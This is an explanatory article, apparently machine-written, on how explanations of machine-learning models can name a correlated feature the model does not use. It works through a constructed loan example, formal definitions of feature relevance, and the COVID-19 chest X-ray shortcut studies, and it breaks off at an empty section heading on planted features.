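# When an explanation names the wrong feature but fits the data: correlated features and the evaluation of model explanations

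## A prediction, its explanation and a correlated feature

In machine learning, an explanation of a model is an account of why it produced a particular output. Lenders, courts and hospitals use models whose workings nobody can follow by inspection, either because the calculation is too complicated or because the owner keeps it secret, and a large branch of research tries to explain their outputs. When two features of the input tend to occur together, an explanation can name one while the model relies on the other. The explanation is then wrong about the model, but the error is hard to notice because the explanation still agrees with most of the model's predictions and may even describe something true about the world.

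### A loan refused for the wrong stated reason

In a constructed example, a lender's model refuses every applicant who lives in certain postcodes and accepts everyone else. It uses no other information from the application form. When a refused applicant asks why, the lender says the reason was low income. The lender has 1,000 applicants on file.

| | Listed postcode (refused) | Other postcode (accepted) | Total |
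|---|---|---|---|
| Low income | 475 | 25 | 500 |
| Higher income | 25 | 475 | 500 |
| Total | 500 | 500 | 1,000 |

Someone who used the lender's answer to predict a refusal for every low income and an acceptance for every higher one would be right about 950 applicants. The 50 errors would be the 25 applicants with higher incomes whom the model refuses because of their postcode and the 25 with low incomes whom it accepts. For two yes-or-no traits split evenly like these, the correlation coefficient is (475 × 475 − 25 × 25) / (500 × 500) = 0.90, where 0 means no association and 1 means a perfect match.

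The answer is still false, because changing the income on any of the 1,000 forms doesn't change the decision if the postcode stays the same. An applicant who took a second job because of the lender's answer would be refused again.

Fiddler Labs, a company that works on model explainability, describes a similar scenario in its blog post *Causality in Model Explanations and in the Real World*. A credit model relies only on zip code, but an explanation built from observed data attributes the prediction to income because the two features are correlated. Changing each feature while holding the other fixed shows that only zip code affects the prediction.

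A standard notation distinguishes observing a value from setting it, and *What is Proxy Discrimination?* (Tschantz, 2022) applies it to models of this kind. P(refused | low income) is the share of refusals among applicants who have a low income, and P(refused | do(low income)) is the share after someone writes a low income onto every form. In the loan case, the observed shares are 0.95 for low incomes and 0.05 for higher ones. If every income is set to the same value, low or higher, the share is 0.50, because the postcodes don't change and the model still refuses the same 500 people. For the postcode, the share is 1 for a listed postcode and 0 for any other, whether one observes the value or sets it.

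### Features, attributions and rationales

A feature is one piece of the input a model receives, such as income, a word or a region of an image. The outcome is the real-world result the model is built to predict, in this case whether a borrower defaults. The prediction is the model's output, which may not match the outcome. The lender's model predicts default for everyone in the listed postcodes, but some of those people would have repaid.

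Many explanations are feature attributions, which give each feature a number for its contribution to a prediction. *A Synthetic Ground-Truth Framework for the Evaluation of Explainable AI Methods* (2026) defines the attribution for a prediction f(**x**) as a vector **e** = [e₁, …, e_D], in which e_j is the estimated importance of feature x_j. If postcode is listed first and income second, and the values sum to 1, a correct attribution for a refused applicant would be [1, 0]. The lender's answer amounts to [0, 1]. Fiddler Labs points out that a naive algorithm would split the credit equally between two perfectly correlated features, which here gives [½, ½].

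For language models, the features are usually tokens (words or fragments of words), and the attribution gives each token a score. *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* (Sun, 2026) lists several ways to estimate these scores, such as deleting or masking a token and measuring how the output changes, or fitting a simple model to the language model's behaviour near the input. Sun also studies free-text explanations and chains of thought, the step-by-step reasoning a model writes before its answer. The lender's two words are closest to a free-text explanation.

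A rationale is a passage picked out of the input as the ground for a decision. *ERASER* (2019), a benchmark for models that provide rationales, defines them as "snippets that support outputs". "Support" can mean either that a reader could infer the output from the snippet or that the model used the snippet to produce the output. Suppose applicants wrote letters instead of filling in forms. A sentence about low earnings would support the refusal in the first sense, since a reader who inferred the refusal from it would be right 95 times in 100, but not in the second, since the model did not use it.

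### Faithfulness and plausibility

Jacovi and Goldberg (2020), in *Towards Faithfully Interpretable NLP Systems*, distinguish two standards that researchers often confuse. Faithfulness is how accurately an explanation reflects the model's actual reasoning process. Plausibility is how convincing the explanation is to people. Lyu, Apidianaki and Callison-Burch (2024), in *Towards Faithful Model Explanation in NLP*, a survey of more than 110 explanation methods, use two extreme cases to show that neither guarantees the other. A printout of all the model's weights would be perfectly faithful but would convince nobody. If people were asked which features they would use themselves, their answers would make a perfectly plausible explanation that had nothing to do with the model.

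Low income is a much more plausible reason to refuse a loan than postcode, but a reviewer who rejected "postcode" because it seemed odd would be rejecting the true explanation. Lyu and colleagues note that when an explanation is implausible, it may be unfaithful, or the model may really work in a way no person would. Jacovi and Goldberg suggest that an explanation that is plausible but unfaithful may be the worst case. Their example is a judge who takes the stated reasons for a prediction of reoffending to be the ones the model used.

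"Faithful" has no agreed formal definition, as Lyu and colleagues acknowledge. Subhash, Chen and colleagues (2022) found in *What Makes a Good Explanation?* that different papers use the same terms for different quantities. Some researchers, such as Mayne, Kang and colleagues (2026) in *A Positive Case for Faithfulness*, hold that a faithful explanation should help an observer predict the model's behaviour on related inputs. An older measure, fidelity, is the rate at which an explanation, used as a rule, reproduces the model's predictions. The lender's answer has a fidelity of 95%.

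An explanation can have 100% fidelity and still be wrong about which features the model uses. *How do I fool you?* (Lakkaraju and Bastani, 2019) proves this with two features, x₁ and x₂, that always have the same value. The model outputs 1 when x₂ ≥ 0, and the explanation is the rule "1 when x₁ ≥ 0". The two agree on every input that can occur but use no feature in common.

Lakkaraju and Bastani then tested the effect on people. They built a bail model that used race and gender, and an explanation of it that left both out and named earlier jail terms and missed court dates instead, with a fidelity of 98.2%. Forty-one law students each saw either the model itself or one of three explanations, and said whether they would trust the model enough to deploy it. Only 9.1% of those who saw the model said they would, compared with 88% of those who saw the misleading explanation. An explanation that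 mentioned race and gender persuaded only 10%, though its fidelity was slightly higher, at 98.9%. The students' trust depended on which features they saw named. The groups held about ten people each, so the exact percentages mean little, but a gap of that size is unlikely to be due to chance.

The explanation in that experiment hid an objectionable feature. An explanation can also name an objectionable feature that the model doesn't use, which may have happened with COMPAS, a proprietary score that American courts use in bail and parole decisions. The news organisation ProPublica fitted a linear model to the scores, found that race contributed even after accounting for age and criminal history, and accused COMPAS of depending on race. Rudin (2018), in *Stop Explaining Black Box Machine Learning Models for High Stakes Decisions*, objects that COMPAS seems to be nonlinear, and that it may well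 not depend on race beyond race's correlation with age and criminal history. *The age of secrecy and unfairness in recidivism prediction* (2018) supports this reading, reporting that machine-learning methods predicted COMPAS scores equally well with and without race as an input. But if the other inputs are enough to reconstruct race, leaving race out would not reduce accuracy even if COMPAS used it.

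Rudin suggests calling such approximations "summaries of predictions", which describes the lender's answer well. It is correct to say that the model refuses 95% of applicants with low incomes, but it is false to tell an applicant "The model refused you because of your low income", even though 950 decisions match that explanation.

### Correlation, proxies and confounders

Two features are correlated when the value of one carries information about the value of the other. They need not have a common cause. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Reichenbach’s Common Cause Principle*, a correlation between A and B seems to indicate that A causes B, that B causes A, or that the two have a common cause, but this does not hold universally. In the loan case, low income may lead people to live in the listed postcodes because rents there are low, so income causes address without a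 third variable. The way records were selected can also create a correlation. If an earlier check let through only applicants with either a good income or a good address, everyone on file with a low income would have a good address, even in a town where income and address were unrelated.

A confounder is a common cause of two variables, which makes them correlated although neither causes the other. A common example is hot weather, which raises both ice-cream sales and burglaries. Parents' wealth could be a confounder if it affected both what applicants earn and where they live. Epidemiologists, who need to know which variables to adjust for when they estimate an effect, use a more technical definition. *On the definition of a confounder* (2013) defines a confounder as a variable, fixed before the exposure under study, that belongs to a minimal set of variables sufficient to remove the bias.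 The paper uses "surrogate confounder" for a variable that can reduce the bias but never helps to eliminate it; other authors write "proxy confounder".

Here, a proxy is a feature that predicts the outcome, or the model's output, only through its correlation with another feature. *Discrimination, artificial intelligence, and algorithmic decision-making* (2025) gives the example of a bank whose system learns from twenty years of records that people in postcode F-67075 tend to default. The records contain nothing about skin colour, but if the postcode correlates with racial origin, a bank that acts on the prediction harms people of a certain origin.

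Tschantz points out that people use "proxy" for two different relations. "Zip code is a proxy for race in lending" means that the two are associated, so one could more or less recover race from the zip code. "The credit scoring model uses zip code as a proxy for race" adds a claim about what the model does. In the constructed case, income is a proxy for postcode only by association, since one can guess the postcode from income but the model doesn't use income.

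Which feature is the proxy also depends on what one is predicting. The model uses the postcode, so income is the proxy when predicting its decision. When predicting whether borrowers will default, the postcode may be the proxy instead, if low income makes people miss payments and the address has no effect of its own. In that case, the lender's answer would correctly identify why borrowers default but not which feature the model used.

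### World, data, model and explanation

People often disagree about whether an explanation is "right" because they compare it with different things. Evaluation involves four things: the world, where incomes, addresses and defaults have their causes; the data, a limited record of the world, which here consists of 1,000 forms and whatever the lender knows about repayment; the model; and the explanation. Each kind of evaluation compares two of these, except that plausibility also involves people's expectations.

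| Evaluation | What it compares | Result for "low income" |
|---|---|---|
| Faithfulness | Explanation and model | Fails; the model does not use income |
| Fidelity | Explanation and model, only on inputs found in the data | 950 of 1,000 decisions match |
| Data-alignment | Explanation and world | Passes if low income does make default likelier |
| Plausibility | Explanation and people's expectations | Probably passes |
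| Predictive accuracy | Model and data | No bearing on the explanation |
| Causal study of borrowers | Data and world | Could show whether income affects default; no bearing on the model |

Data-alignment is the entry that readers most easily mistake for faithfulness. It is the match between an explanation and the true relationships between features and outcome. In *From Model Explanation to Data Misinterpretation*, Wang, Ragodos and colleagues (2024) reviewed 181 studies, mostly in business research, that applied SHAP or LIME, two widely used attribution methods. Both methods describe how features relate to a model's predictions, but in about 42.5% of the studies, researchers took the results as evidence of how features relate to the outcome itself, such as what drives hotel guests' satisfaction. *Local Additive Feature Attribution* (2026) lists confusing attributions with causal effects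 among the major sources of misinterpretation in high-stakes fields.

The right comparison depends on the purpose. Chen, Janizek and colleagues (2020), in *True to the Model or True to the Data?*, argue that a refused applicant who wants to know what to change needs an attribution that is true to the model, whereas a biologist looking for the genes behind a drug response cares little about the particular model and wants one that is true to the data. *FADO* (2026), a method for estimating causal effects from tables of data, relies on a similar distinction between the features a model uses for its predictions and the features a person should intervene on. In the lender's town, an applicant who wants a loan would have to move house, while a charity that wants fewer defaults might do better to raise incomes. Raskutti, Sankaran and Ye (2026), in *Null importance*, formally set out several finer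 distinctions among the senses in which a feature can matter.

The lender's answer raises two questions. The first is in what sense the data support an explanation that is false of the model, given that the 950 matching decisions are real and the link between income and default may be real too. The second is which tests would show that the explanation is false, given that the two features point to the same decision for 950 of the 1,000 applicants.

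## What it means for a feature to matter to the model, the data or the world

Whether the data support the lender's answer depends on what it means for income to matter, and researchers use "matter" in several senses. Raskutti and colleagues separate these senses by defining, for each, when a feature does not matter. They call such a definition a null importance, after the null hypothesis in statistics, the assumption that there is no effect.

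Applying their definitions to the lender requires knowing who repays. Suppose all 1,000 applicants eventually get a loan from somebody, low income makes people more likely to default, and the address has no effect of its own. In every postcode, the chance of default is 20% for people with low incomes and 5% for everyone else. Because 475 of the 500 people in the listed postcodes have low incomes, the default rate there is (475 × 20% + 25 × 5%) / 500 = 19.25%. In the other postcodes it is (25 × 20% + 475 × 5%) / 500 = 5.75%.

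### Five definitions of irrelevance

In the formulas below, Xⱼ is the feature in question, X₋ⱼ is all the other features, Y is the outcome and f is the model.

Functional irrelevance is a property of the model alone. A feature is functionally irrelevant if changing it while the other features stay the same never changes the output. Formally, there is a function g of the other features, x₋ⱼ, such that f(x) = g(x₋ⱼ) for every possible input x, including combinations of values that no applicant has.

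The statistical definitions concern how a feature relates to the outcome. A feature is marginally irrelevant when I(Xⱼ; Y) = 0, where I is mutual information, the amount by which knowing one variable reduces uncertainty about another. The outcome then has the same distribution at every value of the feature. A feature is conditionally irrelevant when I(Xⱼ; Y | X₋ⱼ) = 0, which means that it adds no information about the outcome once all the other features are known.

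A feature is irrelevant in the risk-based sense if leaving it out does not raise the lowest average prediction error that any model of a chosen type can reach. If R* is that lowest error with all the features and R*₋ⱼ is the lowest error without feature j, then feature j is irrelevant when R*₋ⱼ = R*.

A feature Xⱼ is causally irrelevant to an outcome Y when P(Y | do(Xⱼ = a)) = P(Y | do(Xⱼ = b)) for all values a and b. Setting the feature to a different value then does not change the probability of any outcome.

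| Definition | Income | Postcode |
|---|---|---|
| Functional | Irrelevant: changing it alters no decision | Relevant: changing it alters every decision |
| Marginal statistical | Relevant: default rates of 20% and 5% | Relevant: default rates of 19.25% and 5.75% |
| Conditional statistical | Relevant: 20% and 5% within each set of postcodes | Irrelevant: no difference within either income group |
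| Risk-based (squared error) | Relevant: the lowest error rises from 0.1038 to 0.1048 without it | Irrelevant: the lowest error stays at 0.1038 |
| Causal | Relevant: setting it to low or higher gives 20% or 5% | Irrelevant: 12.5% default wherever everyone lives |

The model does not use income, although income matters in the world. It uses the postcode, whose only connection with default is an association that disappears among people with the same income.

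The risk-based row depends on the measure of error. Squared error compares a predicted chance of default with the outcome, counted as 1 for default and 0 for repayment. If the lender counted wrong yes-or-no guesses instead, the best guess for every applicant would be "will repay", since no group defaults more than half the time. That guess is wrong for 12.5% of applicants whether or not the lender knows their incomes, so income would be irrelevant too.

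Relevance can also be defined with respect to the model's decision instead of the outcome Y. Income is then marginally relevant, because the model refuses 95% of people with low incomes and 5% of the others, but it is conditionally irrelevant given the postcode. Raskutti and colleagues use this approach to interpret demographic parity, which requires a prediction to be independent of a protected trait, as marginal irrelevance, and counterfactual fairness as causal irrelevance. The lender's model would violate a rule that both income groups must have equal refusal rates, but it would satisfy a rule that no decision may change with the income on the form.

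### When the definitions agree

In the loan case, the marginal and conditional definitions disagree about the postcode because it is correlated with income. *A Guide to Feature Importance Methods for Scientific Inference* (Ewald, Bothmann and colleagues, 2024) describes the same pattern with an outcome Y that equals X₁ and a second feature, X₂, that equals X₁ plus a little noise. X₂ carries information about Y, but X₁ already contains all of it. The postcode is a noisy copy of income in much the same way.

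If a feature is independent of all the others, conditional irrelevance implies marginal irrelevance, as Raskutti and colleagues prove. But a marginally irrelevant feature can still be conditionally relevant. For example, if two fair coins are tossed and the outcome is 1 when they land differently and 0 otherwise, neither coin alone helps to predict the outcome, but together they determine it.

Marginal and causal relevance coincide when the feature's values are randomly assigned. If a housing lottery had decided where the 1,000 applicants lived, the default rate would be about 12.5% in both sets of postcodes, and this lack of association would correctly indicate that postcode has no effect on default. But conditional irrelevance doesn't rule out an effect. Suppose the form also recorded savings, and low income led to default only by using up savings. Income would then add nothing to a prediction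 that already used savings, but it would still be a cause of default.

The functional and conditional definitions agree, given some smoothness conditions, if the model computes the outcome exactly from the features and the other features don't determine the one in question. The lender's model is far from meeting these conditions because it doesn't predict defaults exactly. Even for a perfect model, the definitions can disagree when one feature is an exact copy of another. Suppose x₁ and x₂ are always equal and the outcome is ½x₁ + ½x₂. A model with that formula depends on both features, but each is conditionally irrelevant because the other supplies the same value.

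Risk-based and conditional relevance coincide only if the true probabilities alone minimise the measure of error and the chosen type of model can express them. For a yes-or-no outcome, squared error meets the first requirement, but counting wrong guesses doesn't. The second requirement fails if, for example, X₂ and the outcome both equal X₁² but the analyst allows only linear models. X₂ adds no information once X₁ is known, but a linear model can't square X₁, so it predicts much worse without X₂.

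Functional and causal relevance are the hardest to connect, because a model's calculation is separate from the causes at work in the world. Cheng, Xu and colleagues (2024), in *Linking Model Intervention to Causal Interpretation in Model Explanation*, work out when a model's response to a changed feature indicates that the feature is a direct cause of the outcome. They switch a feature on and off, hold the others fixed, and average the change in the model's output over the data. This average differs from zero exactly when the feature is a direct cause, provided that the model gives the true probability for every combination of features, there are no unobserved variables, no feature is an effect of the outcome, and independence in the data reflects the causal structure.

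A model that met these conditions in the lender's town would estimate a 20% chance of default for low incomes and 5% for higher ones. Changing the income would move its estimate by 15 percentage points, and changing the postcode wouldn't move it. If the form left out income, the best possible model would estimate 19.25% for the listed postcodes and 5.75% for the others. Changing the postcode would then move the estimate by 13.5 points, although moving house would have no effect on anyone's chance of default. Cheng and colleagues accept such a proxy as a suitable substitute for the missing cause. That is reasonable for someone who wants to know whether the model has picked up a real mechanism, but it would mislead a charity deciding whether to help people move.

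### How the definitions separate in simulations

Raskutti and colleagues simulated ten mechanisms, each with 18 features, twelve of them pure noise. In the mechanism closest to the loan case, three features determine the outcome, and each has a highly correlated copy that contributes nothing. The copies are marginally relevant but irrelevant by every other definition. Ranking features by their correlation with the outcome gave the copies importance. The lasso, a regression method that sets many coefficients to zero, did not. Knockoffs, a method that compares each feature with a synthetic stand-in that has the same correlations but no link of its own to the outcome, also gave the copies no importance. However, it needed larger samples to distinguish the copies reliably from the original features.

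In another mechanism, the formula for the outcome uses both features in each correlated pair. Methods that track the model's calculation gave both features high importance. Leave-one-covariate-out, which retrains a model without the feature and measures how much the error grows, gave hardly any to either, because the retrained model could use the other feature in its place. Both results are correct, because the formula contains both features but a forecaster could drop either one with little loss of accuracy.

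For most methods, the researchers used the true formula as the model so that training errors could not affect the comparison. In the mechanism closest to the loan case, that formula uses the causes and ignores the copies, so the definitions don't all select the same features even though the model is right about the world. The lender's model relies on the copy and ignores the cause, so what matters to the model also differs from what matters in the world.

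The choice of definition also changed the findings on real data. The team trained a model to tell ductal from lobular tumours in 461 samples, using 300 molecular features, and compared twelve methods of measuring importance. A typical feature had a correlation of about 0.72 with at least one other. Integrated gradients, which adds up a model's sensitivity to a feature along a path from a baseline input, gave high importance to the protein beta-catenin, while knockoffs gave no evidence that it added information to the other features. Conversely, knockoffs and the lasso gave high importance to one microRNA, although the model's output hardly varied with it. A biologist using these results to choose molecules for the next experiment would pick different ones depending on the method.

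### Three meanings of "supported by the data"

Someone who calls an explanation "supported by the data" may mean that it predicts the model's outputs, that the feature it names is associated with the outcome, or that this feature causes the outcome. The explanation "low income" is supported in all three senses, even though the model did not use income. The explanation matches 950 of the 1,000 decisions, people with low incomes default four times as often, and low income causes them to default.

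The three meanings require different evidence. The forms and the decisions are enough to show that an explanation predicts the model's outputs. *ExplainerPFN* (2026) presents a method for estimating attributions from these alone, without access to the model. The paper acknowledges that such attributions can only be true to the data.

Showing that a feature is associated with the outcome also requires repayment records. *All Explanations are Wrong, But Many Are Useful (2026)* distinguishes a pattern in the observed data from one in the population behind them. Here we can safely infer the second from the first, at least for similar applicants, because a gap of 15 percentage points between two groups of 500 is far too large to be luck. The paper treats the model, the observed data, the population and the causal mechanism as nested levels, and claims about each level need stronger justification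 than claims about the one before. But a claim that is true at a higher level can be false at a lower one, as the lender's answer shows.

Showing that the feature causes the outcome requires an experiment or assumptions about the causes at work. The 1,000 forms could contain the same default rates if wealthy parents gave some applicants both better jobs and help with repayments. According to *xplainfi* (2026), which describes a software package for computing importance scores, no score implies a causal effect, although a score of zero can be equivalent to conditional independence under suitable measures of error.

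A feature can be associated with lower risk in the data even when it raises the risk in the world. *Conceptual challenges for interpretable machine learning* (Watson, 2022) describes a model for triaging pneumonia patients that gave those with a history of asthma a low risk of death. The association was real, because doctors knew that asthma made pneumonia more dangerous and sent these patients quickly to intensive care, where the extra attention lowered their death rate. "Asthma lowers the risk" therefore described both the model and the records correctly, but a hospital that acted on it might have withheld the care that kept these patients alive.

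Wang and colleagues measured how often explanations of a model also describe the outcome correctly. They simulated data with known effects, trained models on them, and checked whether SHAP and LIME recovered the direction and relative strength of each effect. The explanations often looked accurate on average, but some were far off even when the model predicted well. Correlation between features contributed most to the errors among the data properties the team varied.

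### Truth to the model and truth to the data

An explanation can be true of the model but false of the data, or the reverse. *Sibyl* (2021), a study of child-welfare screeners who worked with a risk model, takes a similar distinction from Robnik-Sikonja and Bohanec, who separate how well an explanation describes the model from how well it predicts real-world outcomes. If a bug makes a lender's software refuse every odd-numbered application, an explanation that cites the application number is true of the software, even though the number has nothing to do with repayment.

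| | True to the data | False of the data |
|---|---|---|
| True to the model | "Low income", from a lender whose model refuses people with low incomes | "Odd application number", from the lender with the bug |
| False of the model | "Low income", from the lender that refuses by postcode | "Odd application number", from the lender that refuses by postcode |

Repayment records can show that the explanations in the right-hand column are wrong, but they can't distinguish the two lenders who say "low income", because those lenders differ only in their models.

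"Postcode" correctly explains the original lender's decisions, but its place in the table depends on what it is taken to claim. It is true if it means that postcode is associated with default in the data, but false if it means that postcode causes default. "Asthma lowers the risk" is ambiguous in the same way. To avoid this ambiguity, *Beyond Explainable AI (XAI)* (2026) also separates correlational from causal explanations, for both the model and the world. The screeners in *Sibyl* mostly wanted accurate information about the case in front of them, so they could easily have mistaken a description of the model for a description of the world.

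### Whether only functional relevance explains

On a stricter view, only functionally relevant features explain a model's decisions, so none of this makes "low income" an explanation. If the model never used income, "low income" is at best a summary of its decisions.

The philosopher James Woodward's account of causal explanation, which Watson adopts, supports this view when the refusal is what is being explained. On that account, an explanation must rest on accurate generalisations. Setting the named factor to its actual value must produce the result, and setting it to some other value must change the result in the way the explanation describes. "Postcode" meets these conditions, but "low income" fails because no decision depends on the income on the form.

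But the same test gives the opposite result when used to explain why a borrower defaulted. Raising a low income lowers the chance of default from 20% to 5%, while changing the address has no effect. Watson gives the example of Jack, an invented patient with no symptoms whom a model diagnoses with a rare disease. Jack may want to know why the model reached the diagnosis or why he has the disease, and a correct answer to one question can be wrong for the other. Karimi (2026), in *Position*, argues more generally that questions about data, models and decisions are all causal questions, and that the causal model of the relevant system determines the right answer. By that standard, functional relevance is the right test for explaining a model's output but not the only test for explanations in general, and association alone explains neither the refusal nor the default.

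Income might even help to explain the refusal. If low earnings forced an applicant to live in a listed postcode, then with higher earnings some years earlier, the applicant might have lived elsewhere and got the loan. This causal explanation names a functionally irrelevant feature. It is a claim about the applicant's life rather than the model's calculation, and it would need evidence about why people live where they do.

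The lender also can't defend "low income" by pointing out that science explains with false models. The ideal gas law treats molecules as if they didn't interact, but students who learn it still understand something real about pressure and temperature, because it leaves out small influences and keeps the ones that matter. "Low income" leaves out the only feature that matters to the model and includes one that doesn't.

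Functional relevance isn't always enough to explain an output, either. If the lender's model used income only for applicants outside the listed postcodes, income would be functionally relevant to the model as a whole but would play no part in refusing an applicant from a listed postcode. Raskutti and colleagues therefore also define functional relevance locally, for the inputs around a particular case. A model that Ewald and colleagues use in a proof is a more extreme example. It computes x₁ − x₂, where the two features always have the same value. The output depends on both features, since changing either one alone would change it, but it is zero for every input that occurs.

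## Why ordinary data cannot show which of two correlated features a model uses

A reviewer who doubts the lender's answer will usually have the application forms, the model's decisions and perhaps the repayment records. If income and postcode always pointed to the same decision, no amount of this data would show which one the model used.

### Two models with the same record

Suppose one lender refuses applicants from certain postcodes and another refuses applicants with low incomes. If every low-income applicant lives in one of those postcodes and everyone else lives elsewhere, both lenders refuse the same people, so we can't tell from their records which lender uses which feature.

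1. On every available form x, the two features have the same value: a(x) = b(x).
2. One model applies a rule h to the postcode and the other applies the same rule to the income, so their outputs are h(a(x)) and h(b(x)).
3. The two models therefore give the same output on every available form.
4. A check on the record uses only the forms, the outputs and the known outcomes.
5. These are the same for both models, so the check gives the same result for both.

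In *Reliability, Faithfulness, and the Limits of Post-hoc Explanations of Opaque Scientific Models*, Oh and Jin (2026) use this argument against relying on validation, which means testing a model on data kept out of its training. The argument applies to accuracy and fidelity, since both depend only on the record, and to some explanation methods. For example, ExplainerPFN estimates attributions without access to the model, so it would have to give both lenders the same attribution, which would be wrong for at least one of them.

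More data of the same kind doesn't help. If the two features also agree for every new applicant, a model that uses one still makes the same decisions as a model that uses the other. If the features disagree for an applicant, the decision about that person can reveal which one the model uses. A test must therefore use inputs on which the features differ, or examine something other than the model's outputs.

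### When the features sometimes disagree

In the original loan case, income and postcode predict different decisions for 50 of the 1,000 applicants. Anyone who looks at the model's decisions on these 50 can reject "low income" as its rule.

A small random sample may not include any cases where the two features disagree. If they disagree in 5% of a large population, the chance that a sample of 50 contains no such case is 0.95⁵⁰, or about 8%. It takes a sample of 59 to bring that chance below 5%, and 90 to bring it below 1%. If the features disagree in only 1% of the population, the chance for a sample of 50 is about 61%.

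Even when the sample includes separating cases, an average over all applicants can hide them, and the lender's answer still has a fidelity of 95%. Comparing predictions with repayment records is no more informative. With the default rates given earlier, a rule that predicts default for everyone with a low income would be correct for 57.5% of applicants, and one that predicts it for everyone in a listed postcode would be correct for 56.75%. Chance could easily produce a gap that small.

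The separating cases may also be unusual in other ways. If the higher earners in the listed postcodes had all moved to town recently, a model that refused newcomers would treat them the same way as one that refused by postcode. Two or three cases are too few to show whether a model relies entirely on one feature or gives some weight to both.

### Chest X-rays from two sources

Early in the COVID-19 pandemic, several teams reported neural networks that detected the disease in chest X-rays with high accuracy. DeGrave, Janizek and Lee (2020), in *AI for radiographic COVID-19 detection selects shortcuts over signal*, trained networks in the same way and investigated what they relied on. The negative images came from a set of 112,120 X-rays from one American hospital, and the positive images came from a collection of 408 X-rays from journal figures and websites. Any systematic difference between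 the two sources therefore matched the diagnosis, and a network could use it as a shortcut, a feature that predicts the label in the training data without being a sign of the disease.

DeGrave and colleagues measured performance by AUC, the probability that a network scores a random positive image higher than a random negative one. Guessing gives 0.5 and perfect ranking gives 1. The networks averaged 0.992 on held-out images from the same sources as their training data, but only 0.76 on images from hospitals in and around Valencia, Spain, losing about half of their advantage over guessing. Networks trained on the Spanish images fell from 0.995 to 0.70 when tested on the other dataset, even though the Spanish positive and negative images came from the same region.

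The high score on images from the original sources could not reveal the problem, because the shortcuts were as useful there as they had been in training. The score might have been lower elsewhere because the journal figures showed more obvious disease than the Spanish images, whose labels came from laboratory tests. To check this, the team counted a Spanish image as positive only if a radiologist had also noted signs of COVID-19. The AUC of networks trained on these labels still fell from 0.973 to 0.74.

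Heat maps of the images suggested what some of the shortcuts were. They often highlighted image edges, the outline of the heart, and laterality markers, the letters that show which side of the patient is which. They sometimes highlighted the lungs too. The team then tested the markers directly by swapping them between a positive and a negative image. The negative image's predicted log odds of COVID-19 rose from −13.86 to −0.01, a change in probability from about one in a million to one half. The positive image's log odds fell from 10.00 to 4.37, which still left a probability of nearly 99%.

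For comparison, DeGrave and colleagues swapped 1,000 random patches of the same size. None lowered the positive image's score as much as the marker did, and only four raised the negative image's score more than the marker did. So the network was responding to the marker, not just to the pasting of a patch. It also used something else, because it still classified the positive image as positive without its original marker.

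Testing at new hospitals exposes only the shortcuts that stop working there. DeGrave and colleagues trained networks to recognise a patient's sex or the direction from which the X-ray was taken, and these networks reached an AUC of at least 0.949 even on a dataset they were not trained on. If either feature is related to COVID-19 status in both datasets, a network can use it and still pass an external test. DeGrave and colleagues conclude that genuine signs of disease accounted for only a minority of their COVID-19 networks' performance. The Allen School (2021), the computer science school where they worked, reported that several hospitals had received COVID-Net, one of the models in question, though it was unclear whether they used it for patients or only for research.

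### A reliable model with a faithful explanation

Oh and Jin argue that even knowing which features a model uses would not show how the phenomenon itself works, however well the model predicts it. They represent the phenomenon as a function f, the model that approximates it as h\*, and the explanation of the model as g\*. A model is reliable if its predictions match the outcomes of f, and an explanation is faithful if g\* correctly describes h\*. Neither standard requires h\* to work the way f does.

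The first of their three supporting cases is the chest X-rays. The heat maps showed laterality markers the same way they showed cloudy lungs, and nothing in the maps identified the markers as irrelevant to disease. Researchers could tell the markers were irrelevant because they knew where the images came from and what radiologists look for.

A shortcut could also work in every population anyone can test. Suppose sick patients were always positioned differently from healthy ones during imaging. A network that read the position instead of the disease would pass every external test. A sick patient imaged in a healthy patient's position would reveal the shortcut, but by assumption no such patient turns up. To detect it, someone would have to edit an image or find a ward that images everybody in the same position. Both require knowledge of the disease or the hospital that neither the model's accuracy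 nor the explanation provides.

In the last case, the model agrees with the phenomenon on every input and uses no shortcut. Oh and Jin imagine two such models that compute the same function by different internal steps, only one of which works as the phenomenon does. Both are perfectly reliable, and each can have a perfectly faithful explanation. A scientist with the matching model would be right about the phenomenon's mechanism only by luck, because the other model would have given equally good evidence.

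This last case is about mechanisms more than features. If a model matched f on every possible input, including combinations that never occur, changing a feature would affect the model and f in the same way, so a faithful attribution would identify the inputs f depends on. The steps between input and outcome would remain unknown. In practice, nobody can check every possible input, so the undetectable shortcut is the more pressing problem for evaluating explanations.

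Reliabilists hold that a belief can be justified because a reliable process produced it, even if nobody knows why the process works. Oh and Jin accept this for predictions. A bank may be justified in expecting more defaults in the listed postcodes if its forecasts there have a good record. But that record doesn't justify the claim that living in those postcodes causes default, which would be false in the lender's town.

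Another reply is to build causal knowledge into the model, so that it can only use features that belong to the mechanism. Oh and Jin agree that a faithful explanation could then describe part of the real mechanism. But they argue that the modeller supplied that part, so the model's reliability and the explanation's faithfulness didn't establish it. The causal assumptions therefore need their own evidence, though this is no reason to avoid such models.

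On what Oh and Jin call the strong reading, a faithful explanation of a reliable model shows how the phenomenon actually works. Their argument rules out this claim unless there is further evidence, and they leave open how much would be enough. They accept the weak reading, on which the explanation suggests how the phenomenon might work, but only if the suggestion fits existing theory, agrees with evidence from better-understood systems or can be tested.

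### What does separate the features

The simplest way to find out which feature a model uses is to read the model. If a lender computes a score as w₁ × postcode + w₂ × income and w₂ is zero, the score doesn't depend on income, however closely income and postcode are correlated. This requires access to the model, and the model must be small enough to understand. The owner of COMPAS kept its formula secret, and a deep network has too many weights for anyone to tell by reading them whether it uses a laterality marker. Even in a simple formula, the size of a weight depends on the units, so income in pounds would have a smaller weight than the same income in thousands of pounds.

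A reviewer without access to the model can look for cases in which the features disagree. In the lender's files, choosing 25 forms from each combination of income and postcode would give 50 such cases among 100 forms, compared with about five in a random sample of 100. The reviewer has to know which features to compare. *Training certified detectives to track down the intrinsic shortcuts* describes one way to find candidates in X-ray datasets, using classifiers that each look for one shortcut, such as image sharpness or contrast. If such a classifier can distinguish positive from negative images, the shortcut is present in the data. The study found sharpness and contrast shortcuts in COVIDx, a public dataset from computer scientists, but not in three datasets that medical professionals had curated. The method shows which shortcuts a model could learn, but not whether it has learned them.

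If no separating cases exist, the reviewer can create them by editing inputs. Someone who can submit forms to the lender's model need only change the income on a few and leave the postcode alone. Swapping the laterality markers works the same way. Edits to images are harder to interpret because they can change more than the intended feature or produce an image unlike any in the training data. Tests that delete the features an explanation names have the same problem.

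All these methods work best when somebody already suspects a particular feature, but people often use explanations to find features nobody suspected. To test whether an explanation method can do that, researchers plant a feature in the training data, make sure the model uses it, and see whether the method finds it.

### Early tests with planted features

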